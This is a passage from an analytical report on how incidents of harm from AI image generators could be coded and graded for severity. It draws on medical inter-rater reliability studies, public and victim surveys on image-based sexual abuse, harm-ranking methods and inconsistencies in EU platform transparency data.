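For the first company, this gives 244 × 0.184 / 0.90, or about 50 cases. The reviewers would have to measure precision separately for the rival, where it is 31%. If they reused the first company's 18.4%, they would estimate 59 cases when there are really 100.

Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction, which also carries the uncertainty about precision and recall through to the result. They describe the corrections for their low-precision categories as upward. By the formula above, that is true only where recall is even lower than precision, meaning that missed cases outnumber false positives.

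### Why annotators disagree, and what helps

Annotators may disagree because facts are missing, rules are vague, categories overlap or their values differ, and an auditor can't tell which from a low kappa. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Asking annotators for their reasons is one way to find the cause. The AI Incident Database's taxonomy of goals, methods and failures, which classifies why incidents happened, stores the passage each code is based on and the annotator's explanation. A later editor can then see whether two people read different facts or drew different conclusions from the same ones.

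Coders have to guess when facts are missing. If the article doesn't mention whether the nurse agreed to a picture, they can't work it out from a definition of consent, so they need a code for "not known". The taxonomy of goals, methods and failures also marks each entry as known or potential, and editors can upgrade it when more evidence appears. Some of the disagreement then shifts to whether there is enough evidence, and Jiao and colleagues' coders had their lowest score on that sort of flag. Extra training won't help much with missing facts, but calling the reporter again might fill some of them in.

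Vague rules are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. One DIVE image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", and its raters gave violence as the reason for harm 28 times and called it not harmful four times. Wang and colleagues quote a rater who noted that the description says paint but that people would see blood without it. The raters knew the prompt said paint, but they had no rule on whether to judge the image with its prompt or as a stranger would see it online.

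Such rules need worked examples that someone has checked against them. Popchanovska and colleagues' rules put a regulator's fine under legal enforcement only, but in their worked example they also code a $10 million fine as a financial remedy. Neither the annotators nor the model received these boundary rules, and the agreement of 0.66 between the two annotators might have been higher with them.

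Some categories overlap even when they are clearly defined. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, the DIVE raters chose "sexual" 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. If a form allowed only one answer, an auditor would record a nearly even split, even though many raters might have accepted both descriptions. Letting coders choose several categories removes this false disagreement.

Researchers who need one code per case can use a rule of precedence instead. Jiao and colleagues applied one to a 2023 case in which pupils at a Spanish school used a "nudification" app against classmates. They coded the harm under dignity and representation, not psychological harm, because it lay in how the app depicted the girls to others. Such a rule makes coders more consistent within one study, but the study's totals still wouldn't match AIAAIC's, because AIAAIC's coders could record both harms. Sidhu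 and colleagues also note that some taxonomies in the AI Incident Database classify why an incident happened, while others classify what harm it caused. Coders who use different taxonomies may therefore give the same incident different codes even if they agree about its cause and its harm.

Annotators who have the same facts, clear rules and the option to assign several codes can still disagree because their values differ. Two people can agree that a cartoon mocks a religion and on what the rule says, but still disagree about whether the mockery is harmful. In such cases, an auditor should choose the panel of annotators in advance and publish the spread of their answers. Stricter instructions would probably raise kappa, but only by making some annotators record judgements they don't hold.

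## How far medical coders agree

Medicine has used dictionaries, severity grades and trained coders for decades, so its record is the best guide to how well these methods would work for image harms. Few researchers have checked that record. Wintner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had formally validated the CTCAE, the severity scale used in cancer research, and that they knew of only two studies of how far clinicians agree when applying it.

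### Anchors for one diagnosis at a time

Newborns are a good test of severity anchors because the adult anchors, such as whether a patient can cook or dress, don't apply to them. In 2019 an international consortium published a severity scale for newborns, with separate tables for 35 common diagnoses and a generic table for everything else. In the table for pauses in breathing, an event counts as life-threatening if the baby urgently needs a breathing tube. Raters using the generic table have to make broader judgements, such as whether a change in the baby's behaviour is "minor" or "major".

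Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues tested the scale at hospitals in Belgium, Japan, Canada and the United States (*Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, 2023). Two observers at each hospital independently graded 30 events using only the CTCAE's generic grades. They then took a 30-minute training module and graded 30 new events with the newborn scale. Each phase covered 120 events.

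| Events | ICC, generic CTCAE grades | ICC, newborn scale | Same grade, CTCAE | Same grade, newborn scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.69 | 67 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| Diagnosis has its own table | 0.65 | 0.80 | 50 of 85 | 57 of 86 |
| Diagnosis has no table | 0.70 | 0.32 | 17 of 35 | 19 of 34 |

The overall ICC hardly changed because a large gain on diagnoses that had their own table was nearly cancelled out by a large loss on the other diagnoses. On those others, observers chose the same grade slightly more often than before, but when they disagreed, they were more often two grades apart, which lowers the ICC.

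The training and the scale were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects, and 34 events is a small sample. But in the second phase, the same trained observers reached agreement of 0.80 with specific anchors and 0.32 without them. A severity scale for image harms should therefore describe each grade separately for fake nudes, forged invoices and other common harms. A generic row for everything else may add very little.

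Each pair of observers also worked in the same hospital. Salaets and colleagues point out that people who work closely together may share intuitions that outsiders don't, and they didn't measure whether a doctor in Belgium would agree with one in Japan.

An earlier study did mix reviewers from different institutions. Lewis, Terrin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-rater reliability of the neonatal adverse event severity scale*, gave 12 reviewers the original report forms for 60 events from a clinical trial. Four reviewers graded each event, and the ICC was 0.63. All four chose the same grade for only 11 of the 60 events.

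Differences in reviewers' strictness accounted for only 3% of the variation in grades, while 34% was unexplained error. This is encouraging for comparing totals, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases, while a strict reviewer's errors don't.

However, the specific tables created a new source of disagreement. Ten of the 12 reviewers at least once used a table the researchers hadn't expected. For example, pneumonia had no table of its own, so some reviewers used one for sepsis. Coders of image harms would face a similar choice with a fake nude used for blackmail, which could go under sexual images or extortion. The dictionary should specify which table to use.

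Written anchors may also work less well when graders have only a picture. In *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, Doerwald-Munoz, Hayward and colleagues (2026) trained 20 radiation therapists to grade redness in photographs of skin on a five-point scale with reference pictures. When the therapists graded the same photographs again at least three hours later, 98% of their scores were within one grade of the first. Agreement between therapists was only fair, and the share of grades that matched a senior colleague's ranged from 10% to 88% across therapists. A company that checks only whether its annotators repeat their own answers could badly overestimate how much other people would agree with them.

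### Agreement on severity, disagreement on cause

Coders have to decide whether an event happened before they can grade it. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), a doctor and a pharmacist searched the records of 250 patients for harm from drugs. The pair reviewed 25 of the patients again a year later, and a second doctor and pharmacist reviewed almost the same 25.

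| Judgement | Kappa, same team a year later | Kappa, two different teams | 95% range for the two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a drug harm the patient? | 0.74 | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.53 |
| How certain is it that the drug was the cause? | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.49 |
| Could staff have prevented it? | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.71 |
| Was it serious? | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

One team reported 37 events and the other 36, but they had only 29 events in common. Only one team reported each of the other 15, and a hospital that compared only the totals would have missed this disagreement.

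The kappa of 0.24 makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The published percentages imply that the teams agreed on only about six cases in which no drug had caused harm. Adding the 29 shared events gives 35 agreements out of 50, or 70%. Because both teams recorded harm so often, chance alone would produce about 61% agreement:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.24 before rounding

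Kappa therefore falls when a finding is very common or very rare. Positive specific agreement, which ignores the cases where both teams found nothing, was 79%.

The kappa for severity may be high partly because the researchers had reduced the five CTCAE grades to two, counting severe, life-threatening and fatal events as serious. The teams could also only compare grades for events that both had found. Even so, the contrast with the other three judgements is large, and it matches what one would expect for image harms.

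Two coders reading the nurse's file would probably agree that losing her income was serious. They might well disagree on the questions where a company has the most to lose: whether she stopped work because of the picture or an older quarrel with her manager, whether this image editor made the picture, and whether a better filter would have blocked it.

In the Dutch study, disagreement about cause affected how many events the teams recorded. Klopotowska and colleagues recorded an event only if a drug was at least a possible cause, so a team that doubted the drug's role recorded nothing. This strengthens the case for recording cause in a separate field, because the teams agreed least about cause.

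A checklist can help people agree on what happened, but it misses many events. The Dutch researchers used a list of warning signs, such as abnormal laboratory results. In the 25 patients, the two teams agreed on 9 of the 11 events linked to a warning sign. In the full study, the list pointed to only 43 of 118 events. A similar list for image harms might include police reports and requests to take a picture down, but it would probably miss most victims who told nobody.

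### Choosing the right term

Coders can agree on what happened and still choose different terms for it. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched for studies of how consistently people use MedDRA, medicine's dictionary of adverse events, and found only one in which two people had coded the same events independently. The two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of 260 events. They differed on only about 5% when compared by broader category, because many of the mismatched terms belonged to the same one.

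The coders were experienced but were using MedDRA for the first time, and the dictionary has changed a great deal since. In a more recent check, reported in *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, a reviewer from the FDA, the US regulator, judged 97% of 3,234 MedDRA codes appropriate. However, the reviewer could see the existing codes, and people are more likely to accept a reasonable code than to choose the same one themselves. Three professional coding companies using SNOMED CT, another large medical vocabulary, chose the same concept only 33% of the time, according to *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*.

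Consistent coding can still mislead readers. Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents in which coders filed suicidal tendencies under "emotional lability". Readers of the summary could not have known what the term covered. A company could mislead readers in the same way by labelling every fake nude "likeness misuse".

Very detailed dictionaries can make a real increase hard to notice. Coders can record insomnia under 11 different preferred terms, and each term may gain only a few cases. AI image companies should therefore publish counts for each detailed term and totals for broader categories.

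Merging categories also makes agreement easier. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people sorted 27 written scenarios with the NCC MERP index, which records how far a medication error got and how much harm it did. Kappa was 0.61 with all nine categories and 0.74 when the researchers merged them into six. Giving people a step-by-step algorithm, on paper or on a computer, made no difference. The participants were given ready-made scenarios, so they didn't have to work with vague or incomplete reports.

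### When organisations code their own reports

In Finland, nurses usually classify the medication errors that colleagues in their own unit report. Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification*, had a researcher recode 288 of these reports from 36 healthcare organisations. The researcher and the original coders reached a kappa of at least 0.41, a lenient threshold, on only 11 of 42 variables. They agreed fairly well on the type of error but poorly on what happened to the patient and what had contributed to the error.

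Two researchers using the same form reached that threshold on 40 of 41 variables. They had first clarified the instructions and reviewed their own answers, so the comparison favors them. Their result still suggests that the form was usable and that much of the disagreement came from reports with too little detail and from coders who had learned to read the instructions differently. Image companies that each code their own incidents would be in much the same position as the Finnish units.

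American manufacturers code their own device reports too. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recode 1,841 reports about AI-enabled devices without seeing the manufacturers' codes. In 119 reports, the model's classification of the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction differed from the manufacturer's. Human judges reviewed a sample of disagreements and, excluding ties, preferred the model's answer 88% of the time. For the IMDRF codes that describe what went wrong with the device, they preferred the model's answer 74% of the time.

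The manufacturers' mistakes both understated and overstated harm. The judges unanimously agreed with the model that one event reported as an injury was a death, and that three reported as deaths were only malfunctions. Manufacturers may also know facts they left out of the written report.

A larger study of device reports found that about 17% of events in which the patient died were filed under categories other than death, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death*, a US government summary. The FDA objected that a report containing the word "death" doesn't necessarily describe a death the device caused, according to the journalists' network ICIJ.

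Outsiders could find these problems only because the FDA publishes the written reports along with the codes. If an image company publishes only a table of categories, outsiders cannot recode its cases. Victims' privacy limits what a company can release, but an independent auditor could see the full reports in confidence.

### Letting the patient answer first

*Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on improving agreement. Cancer patients at 11 hospitals in ten countries filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, and two clinicians then graded each patient independently. The clinicians could see the answers for a randomly chosen half of the patients. The analysis covered 1,013 patients and 17 symptoms.

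The ICC rose significantly for 13 symptoms and fell for diarrhoea. The largest gains were for memory, irritability and concentration. These four symptoms show the range of results:

| Symptom | ICC without answers | ICC with answers | Same grade without answers | Same grade with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory problems | 0.47 | 0.64 | 72% | 73% |
| Anxiety | 0.58 | 0.69 | 60% | 68% |
| Pain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 69% | 68% |
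| Diarrhoea | 0.76 | 0.69 | 84% | 85% |

For memory, clinicians gave the same grade about as often as before, but they were two or more grades apart in 13 patients, down from 24. They also agreed more often that the patient had a problem at all. Both changes raise the ICC. Only anxiety and concentration showed a significant rise in identical grades, so agreement did improve, but by less than the ICCs alone suggest.

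These ICCs also can't be compared directly with the newborn scale's 0.69, because they are for the average of two clinicians' grades, which is more reliable than one clinician's grade. For a single clinician, the ICCs for memory would be about 0.30 without the answers and 0.47 with them.

Humiliation and fear, like anxiety, can't be seen, so a moderator grading the harm from a fake nude should first see the victim's own account, if she is willing to give one. People are usually the best source on private experiences like distress, so copying their answers is better than guessing, even if the two clinicians agreed more only because they copied the same answers.

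Every company would need to use the same questionnaire. When lung cancer patients filled in two different ones for *A study demonstrating users’ preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire*, 8.99% of the grades for six types of symptom were severe or worse on one and 1.84% on the other.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

All these studies start with a case that somebody has already noticed, but many cases go unnoticed. Earlier research cited by Wintner and colleagues found that clinicians miss up to half of the symptoms that their own patients report themselves.

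Some cases also reach the regulator late or not at all. According to RAPS, manufacturers submit more than 95% of US device reports, and the law generally gives them 30 days to do so. BMJ Group describes a 2025 study that found over 400,000 reports filed more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. It also mentions media accounts of manufacturers withholding reports for years. The study's lead author told AHCJ, in *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events study says* (2025), that manufacturers often send a large share of their late reports in a single month. On a chart by filing date, a company clearing its backlog would then look like a sudden rise in adverse events.

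The number of reports a regulator receives about an image generator depends on three things:

reports = images made × harms per image × share of harms reported

Only the second is the rate of harm. In this invented example, the safer product looks far worse:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 50 million | 10 million |
| People harmed | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of them who report it | 2% | 40% |
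| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per million images | 2 | 20 |
| People harmed per million images | 100 | 50 |

Product B harms half as many people per image but has twice as many reports. Dividing reports by the number of images is even more misleading, because it makes B appear ten times worse. B's company may have put a reporting button where victims can find it. If regulators ranked companies by reports, they would reward companies that make reporting harder.

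Spontaneous reports are still useful for discovering new kinds of harm, since a few detailed cases may be enough to start an investigation. Estimating a rate requires looking for cases that nobody reported, as Klopotowska and colleagues did by searching every patient's records. An image company could have auditors search a random sample of its logs to estimate how often the product makes abusive pictures, though the logs wouldn't show what happened to the people pictured.

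### What is worth copying

The evidence is strongest for anchors written for a single kind of harm and for a separate field for cause. A simple judgement of whether a harm was serious also looks promising, although its best result comes from only 25 patients. A shared dictionary with broad and narrow terms is useful because it lets analysts combine cases when coders choose neighbouring terms, but hardly anyone has tested how consistently people use one. The evidence is weaker for generic grades such as "moderate" and for letting each organisation code its own cases.

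*Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes how researchers combined data from many statin trials, which had recorded adverse events in different formats, by converting them to a common system based on MedDRA. An independent body could follow this model with image companies' incident reports if the companies supplied the original descriptions.

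That body should also test its coders before they start. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classifying prescribing errors practised on the same records and discussed their differences. They began collecting data only after reaching a kappa of at least 0.77 for error type and 0.76 for severity. A year later, the lowest kappas were 0.95 and 1.0.

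## Rating severity across different kinds of harm

The medical scales that work best grade one kind of event at a time. Doctors can use them to tell severe nausea from mild nausea, but not to decide whether severe nausea is worse than a severe rash, which they seldom need to do. People who compare image generators do have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, because one product may produce more fake nudes and another more forged invoices. They also use "severity" to mean several different things.

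### Graphic, damaging or widespread

Severity can mean how graphic an image is, how badly it affected someone, or how many people it affected. Suppose a business rival alters a conference photograph to show an accountant shaking hands with a convicted fraudster. The picture shows two people in suits, so a content filter would rate it as safe. But if the accountant's clients believe it and leave, it could end her career.

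| Invented image | How graphic | Worst effect on one person | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gory still for a horror film, showing nobody real | Very | None | None |
| Accountant with the fraudster | Not at all | Loss of a career | One |
| Fake notice that a motorway is closed | Not at all | A wasted hour | 30,000 |

A different image ranks highest in each column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists defamation, scams and blackmail among the harms to individuals from fake content, and a picture doesn't have to be graphic to be used for any of them.

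The effect on a person also depends on how other people react. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, Riya (not her real name), whose peers circulated sexual images with her face edited in. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She didn't go to the police, partly because she feared that publicity would make things worse. An annotator could grade how explicit the images were but couldn't learn about these consequences from the images alone.

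The number of victims is a separate measure from how badly each one was harmed. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year, according to UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026). In some of those countries, this was one child in 25. These figures are alarming, but they don't show how explicit the pictures were or what happened to each child afterwards.

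The OECD's classification avoids this confusion by listing a harm's level of severity separately from its scope and geographic scale, as Hutiri and colleagues note. But a single severity grade still has to combine many factors. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people, had them sort cards describing harmful content, and identified four types of harm and eight dimensions of severity.

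### Who sets the grades

Grades are easiest to check when they are set by written anchors. The UK's Categories A to C describe what an image shows, while the CTCAE's grades describe what happened to a patient. Both kinds of anchor help annotators grade cases within one type of harm. But whoever writes anchors for fake nudes and for forged invoices still has to decide whether grade 3 on one scale is as bad as grade 3 on the other.

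Experts can rank different kinds of harm by severity, which is quick but builds in their own values. Researchers can instead ask the public, whose answers show how bad a harm seems to people who mostly haven't suffered it. Or they can ask victims, who know what happened to them but usually can't compare it with harms they haven't experienced.

### How the public ranks online harms

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, tried to put 66 kinds of content on one scale, from clickbait to child exploitation images. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries and gave each person a random half of the list, with each item described as an imaginary Facebook post. For each post, people said how much they would fine whoever posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could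 enter any sum. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how upsetting the post was.

The money answers separated the kinds of content much more than the upset ratings did. In the United States, child exploitation images had an average upset rating of 4.68, less than twice the 2.48 for clickbait, but their money score was almost 15 times as high as clickbait's. In every country the money scores rose roughly exponentially up the ranking, so the gap between the worst and second-worst kinds of content was much larger than the gap between the two mildest. A five-point scale hides this because nobody can answer higher than 5.

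The 15-fold gap can't be taken literally because Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to make different currencies and incomes comparable, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 550,000. If someone's smallest fine was $50 and their largest was $100, the scores would be 0 and 550,000, although one fine was only double the other. Rescaling does preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's answers, so the finding that the gaps widen towards the top is more reliable than any ratio between scores.

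Countries agreed most closely about the most and least severe content. Overall, the correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines), where 1 would mean the same order. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart, which is half the list. For sexualisation of minors, the gap was 45 places. Non-consensual intimate images of adults ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States. Each kind of content had only about 100 ratings per country, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a company that wanted one worldwide ranking would still have to go against some countries' rankings.

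A fine also measures how much people want to punish the person responsible. Someone might set a low fine for a thoughtless joke that ruined a stranger's life and a high one for a malicious post that nobody saw.

Who is in the picture can also change the rating. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one AI-generated nude each and asked them to imagine that someone had made it from a real person's clothed photograph and then shared it. Within each gender, the bodies differed only in skin tone. Participants rated the harm of creating the image on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.17 when it showed a woman and 4.04 when it showed a man. American participants' average ratings were 3.78 for the Black woman, 4.05 for the East Asian woman and 4.11 for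 the white woman.

These differences are small, and answers to the three questions behind each score were only moderately consistent. (Ratings also differed between groups of raters, as they did in DIVE.) Still, anyone who built a severity scale directly from the American answers would rate the same abuse as less severe when the victim was a Black woman.

The ratings for creating an image and for sharing it were almost the same, at 4.17 and 4.22 for female victims. But the participants knew that the picture in their scenario had been shared, so their ratings are weak evidence for recording a serious harm when a man makes a nude picture of the nurse and shows nobody.

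Henry, Beard and Given (2026, *‘It’s still abuse’*) surveyed 7,231 people in the same three countries and found that judgements depended on who the target was, the relationship involved and how someone used the image. According to University of Michigan News' *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*, people who had little trust in others or in the safety of their neighbourhood also tended to see more harm in online harassment. They may be right about their own situation, since a threat is more serious when nobody will protect you from it.

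### What victims report

The best numbers on effects come from Umbach, Henry and Beard's *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025). They surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. After weighting, 22.6% said that since they turned 18, someone had taken, made, stolen, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of them without permission. The victims then described their most significant experience.

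Of these victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Men and women were about equally likely to be victims, but women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. Almost a third of victims (30.9%) had told nobody, so a severity scale based on complaints would leave out many of them.

Some victims said they had suffered no harm. The questionnaire had no box for this, but 74% of the 274 usable explanations under "other" described no impact. One Dutch woman wrote that the man had kept all the footage to himself and that she didn't consider it a problem. In an earlier survey of 957 victims, which Umbach and colleagues summarise, 61.1% reported negative feelings and 38.9% reported neutral or positive ones. An average grade for "non-consensual intimate image" would therefore be too low for the people who were badly hurt and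 too high for those who weren't bothered.

Interviews reveal harms that a questionnaire may not list. *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a review of 17 articles, describes a study of 16 women that found anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Fontana and colleagues cite an interview study of 75 people that found isolation, broken relationships and a sense that the victim's whole existence was under threat. People who agree to such interviews are unlikely to be typical, so these studies can show which harms belong on a severity scale but not how common each grade is.

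Most of this research is not specifically about AI images. About a third of the victims in the ten-country survey appeared in an altered or artificially created image, but the main figures on harm combine every kind of abuse. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 victims and ten perpetrators in Australia, and they describe research on victims' experiences as particularly sparse. They also report that, until the law changed in 2023, England and Wales excluded sexual deepfakes from their rules on intimate images on the grounds that a fake does less harm. Riya came under pressure to resign over manipulated pictures, and there is too little evidence to support grading all fakes lower.

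The evidence about children has the same gap. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them, but adds that nobody yet knows whether AI-generated abuse imagery causes distinct patterns of trauma. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors* reviews research on child sexual abuse involving technology, including a study in which 68% of the affected children met the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis at some point in their lives. This is strong evidence that such abuse can be very severe, but it covers much more than images and can't be used to rank one kind of image against another.

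Researchers sometimes turn victims' answers into a single number. *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* asked about 16 possible effects, including worse grades, trouble concentrating and thoughts of self-harm, and added up the answers. In a sum like this, worse grades count as much as thoughts of self-harm. The study also analysed the 16 effects one by one, which avoids the problem.

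### How AI Harmonics ranks harms

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rank categories of harm without giving any harm a numerical value. The paper demonstrates the method on incidents from AIAAIC, whose annotators recorded both the category of harm and the group that suffered it.

1. For each harm category, work out what share of the annotations names each of nine groups.
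2. Rank the groups by how severe it is when they are harmed. The demonstration runs, from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects (people whom a system targets), business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public.
3. Draw a curve for each category. Starting with the lowest-ranked group, the horizontal axis adds up the shares and the vertical axis rises by a ninth for each group.
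4. Measure the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1, and sort the categories by it.

With nine groups, the area comes to

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

If all the harm in a category fell on users, who rank sixth, its score would be 5.5 / 9, or 0.61. Political and economic harm had the highest score, 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, reputational harm 0.67 and financial harm 0.51, the lowest.

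Under this formula, the score depends only on who was harmed, so a user who dies and a user who loses a file have the same rank. Political and economic harm comes first because it mostly affects the two groups at the top of the list. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and invite others to replace it, but their conclusion that political and physical harms need urgent attention depends on that order. Reversing it would change every score to 1 minus its old value and move political and economic harm to last place.

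They also say the method uses only the order of the groups and assumes nothing about the distances between them. But the curve rises by the same amount at each group, so the step from investors to workers counts as much as the step from workers to users. Replacing the ranks with other numbers in the same order doesn't change the result, but only because the method converts those numbers back into equally spaced ranks.

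The nurse's case would be awkward to code because she fits two labels. She is a "subject", because someone used a system on her that she didn't control, and she also belongs to a "vulnerable group", because the definition includes women. On its own, her case would score 0.17 under "subject" and 0.72 under "vulnerable group".

Vei and colleagues tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, and by deleting up to 80% of the annotations. The order of the categories hardly changed after the swaps, and political and economic harm still ranked first after the deletions. But a few swaps usually leave the general public near the top, so the test doesn't show how the results would change for a reader who thinks harm to a child is worse than harm to the general public. When they tried every possible order of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged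 from 0.13 to 0.86.

The 816 annotations date from AIAAIC's test of its taxonomy on 39 incidents, so they probably describe only a few dozen events. The method could also work with severity grades for individual incidents, such as those in MIT's tracker. That would be a better use of it, because the grades would then reflect what happened to people.

### Why grades can't simply be added

Severity grades are ordinal, as Vei and colleagues explain. They put cases in order without measuring the distance between them. Annotators may agree that losing money is worse than a minor inconvenience and that bodily injury is worse than losing money, but they would probably disagree about whether the two steps are the same size. The labels 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 record the order as correctly as 1, 2, 3 and 4 do. Any total that changes when the labels change therefore depends on distances the annotators never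 judged.

In this invented example, two firms' products have made the same number of images. Grade 1 is the mildest and grade 4 the most severe.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-1 cases | 100 | 40 |
| Grade-4 cases | 2 | 10 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 4 | 108 | 80 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 1,000 | 2,100 | 10,040 |

With weights of 1 and 4, firm A scores 108 (100 × 1 + 2 × 4) and looks worse than firm B. With weights of 1 and 1,000, the same incidents make firm B look almost five times as bad as firm A. Both sets of weights preserve the order of the grades.

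The ranking reverses where the two totals are equal. If w is the weight of a grade-4 case and a grade-1 case counts as 1, then

100 + 2w = 40 + 10w, so w = 7.5

Anyone who thinks a grade-4 case is more than 7.5 times as bad as a grade-1 case should prefer firm A. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, the same Americans gave both upset ratings and money scores. If clickbait stood for grade 1 and child exploitation images for grade 4, the upset ratings would give a weight of about 1.9 and make firm A look worse, while the money scores would give a weight of about 15 and make firm B look worse.

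### One index or a table of counts

Buyers and regulators have good reasons to want a single index. A school authority can license only one image generator, and an inspector with a small budget has to decide which company to visit first. A report with eight categories and four grades contains 32 counts per company, and each company can advertise the ones that make it look best. People who choose from such a table are already weighing the harms against each other, and an index would at least make the weights explicit.

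The argument against an index is that its weights are value judgements, and a precise-looking total hides them. No experiment can establish how many hours wasted on the motorway equal one ruined career. The weights also affect what companies do. If the mildest cases have a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 4, firm A would improve its score more by preventing ten of its mildest cases than by preventing both of its worst ones.

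A reasonable compromise is to publish the counts by category and grade, and to state the weights alongside any index built from them, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate it. The number of people affected should have its own column, so that an incident that mildly inconvenienced 30,000 drivers isn't recorded the same way as one that affected a single driver.

Sometimes firms can be ranked from the counts alone, without an index. If firm C had 45 grade-1 cases and 12 grade-4 cases from the same number of images, its total would be higher than firm B's under any positive weights. When the order depends on the weights, as with firms A and B, the index's publisher should also publish the ratio of weights at which the order reverses. A school authority may find it hard to say exactly how much worse a grade-4 case is than a grade-1 case, but much easier to say whether it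 is more than 7.5 times as bad.

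## Whether shared categories make company reports comparable

A table of counts by category and grade can help a school authority choose between two firms only if both firms would give the same case the same category and grade. Firms usually code their own cases. When Finnish hospital units coded their own cases on a shared form, an outside researcher often disagreed with them. Technology companies already report under shared categories in two large systems, the EU's database of content moderation decisions and the American hotline for child sexual exploitation. In both, companies have used the same fields to mean different things.

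### Eight platforms, one set of fields

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give a reason when they restrict a user's content. Platforms send a record of each decision to a public database, assign it to one of 17 categories, such as protection of minors, and publish totals in regular transparency reports. From July 2025, the European Commission required them to use a standard template for these reports, and it adjusted the database to match. Most of the decisions concern social media posts rather than the output of image generators, but any scheme in which AI companies classified their own cases would work in much the same way.

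*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses all 630 million records that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. In the field for content type, X labelled nearly all of its records, about 218,000, as "synthetic media" and only a few dozen as text. TikTok filed 169 million records and never used the synthetic label. Pinterest put all its records under "other". It is hard to believe that almost everything X restricted was AI-generated, or that TikTok restricted nothing AI-generated.

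Some of these contrasts could be real, since platforms host different material. But that can't explain why a single platform's figures in the database and in its transparency reports disagree. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, where the numbers should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
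|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions as its records in the database. But Snapchat's report lists fewer actions that followed a notice of illegal content than its database records do, 2,961 compared with 1,755,538.

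Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which figures are right, or whether the gaps come from mistakes, different counting methods or different readings of the rules. Without a comparison group, they also can't say whether the new template helped. But Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner and moderation staff, filled in the fields almost identically. One would expect this if a company's own habits affect the codes at least as much as the official definitions do.

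Most of these fields describe the type of content, the use of automation or how a case began. The evidence about the harm categories is less direct. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the categories overlap. One is a catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms, and its subcategories include nudity and adult sexual material. Anything a platform forbids also violates its terms, so a platform that removes a fake nude could correctly choose either "cyber violence" or the catch-all.

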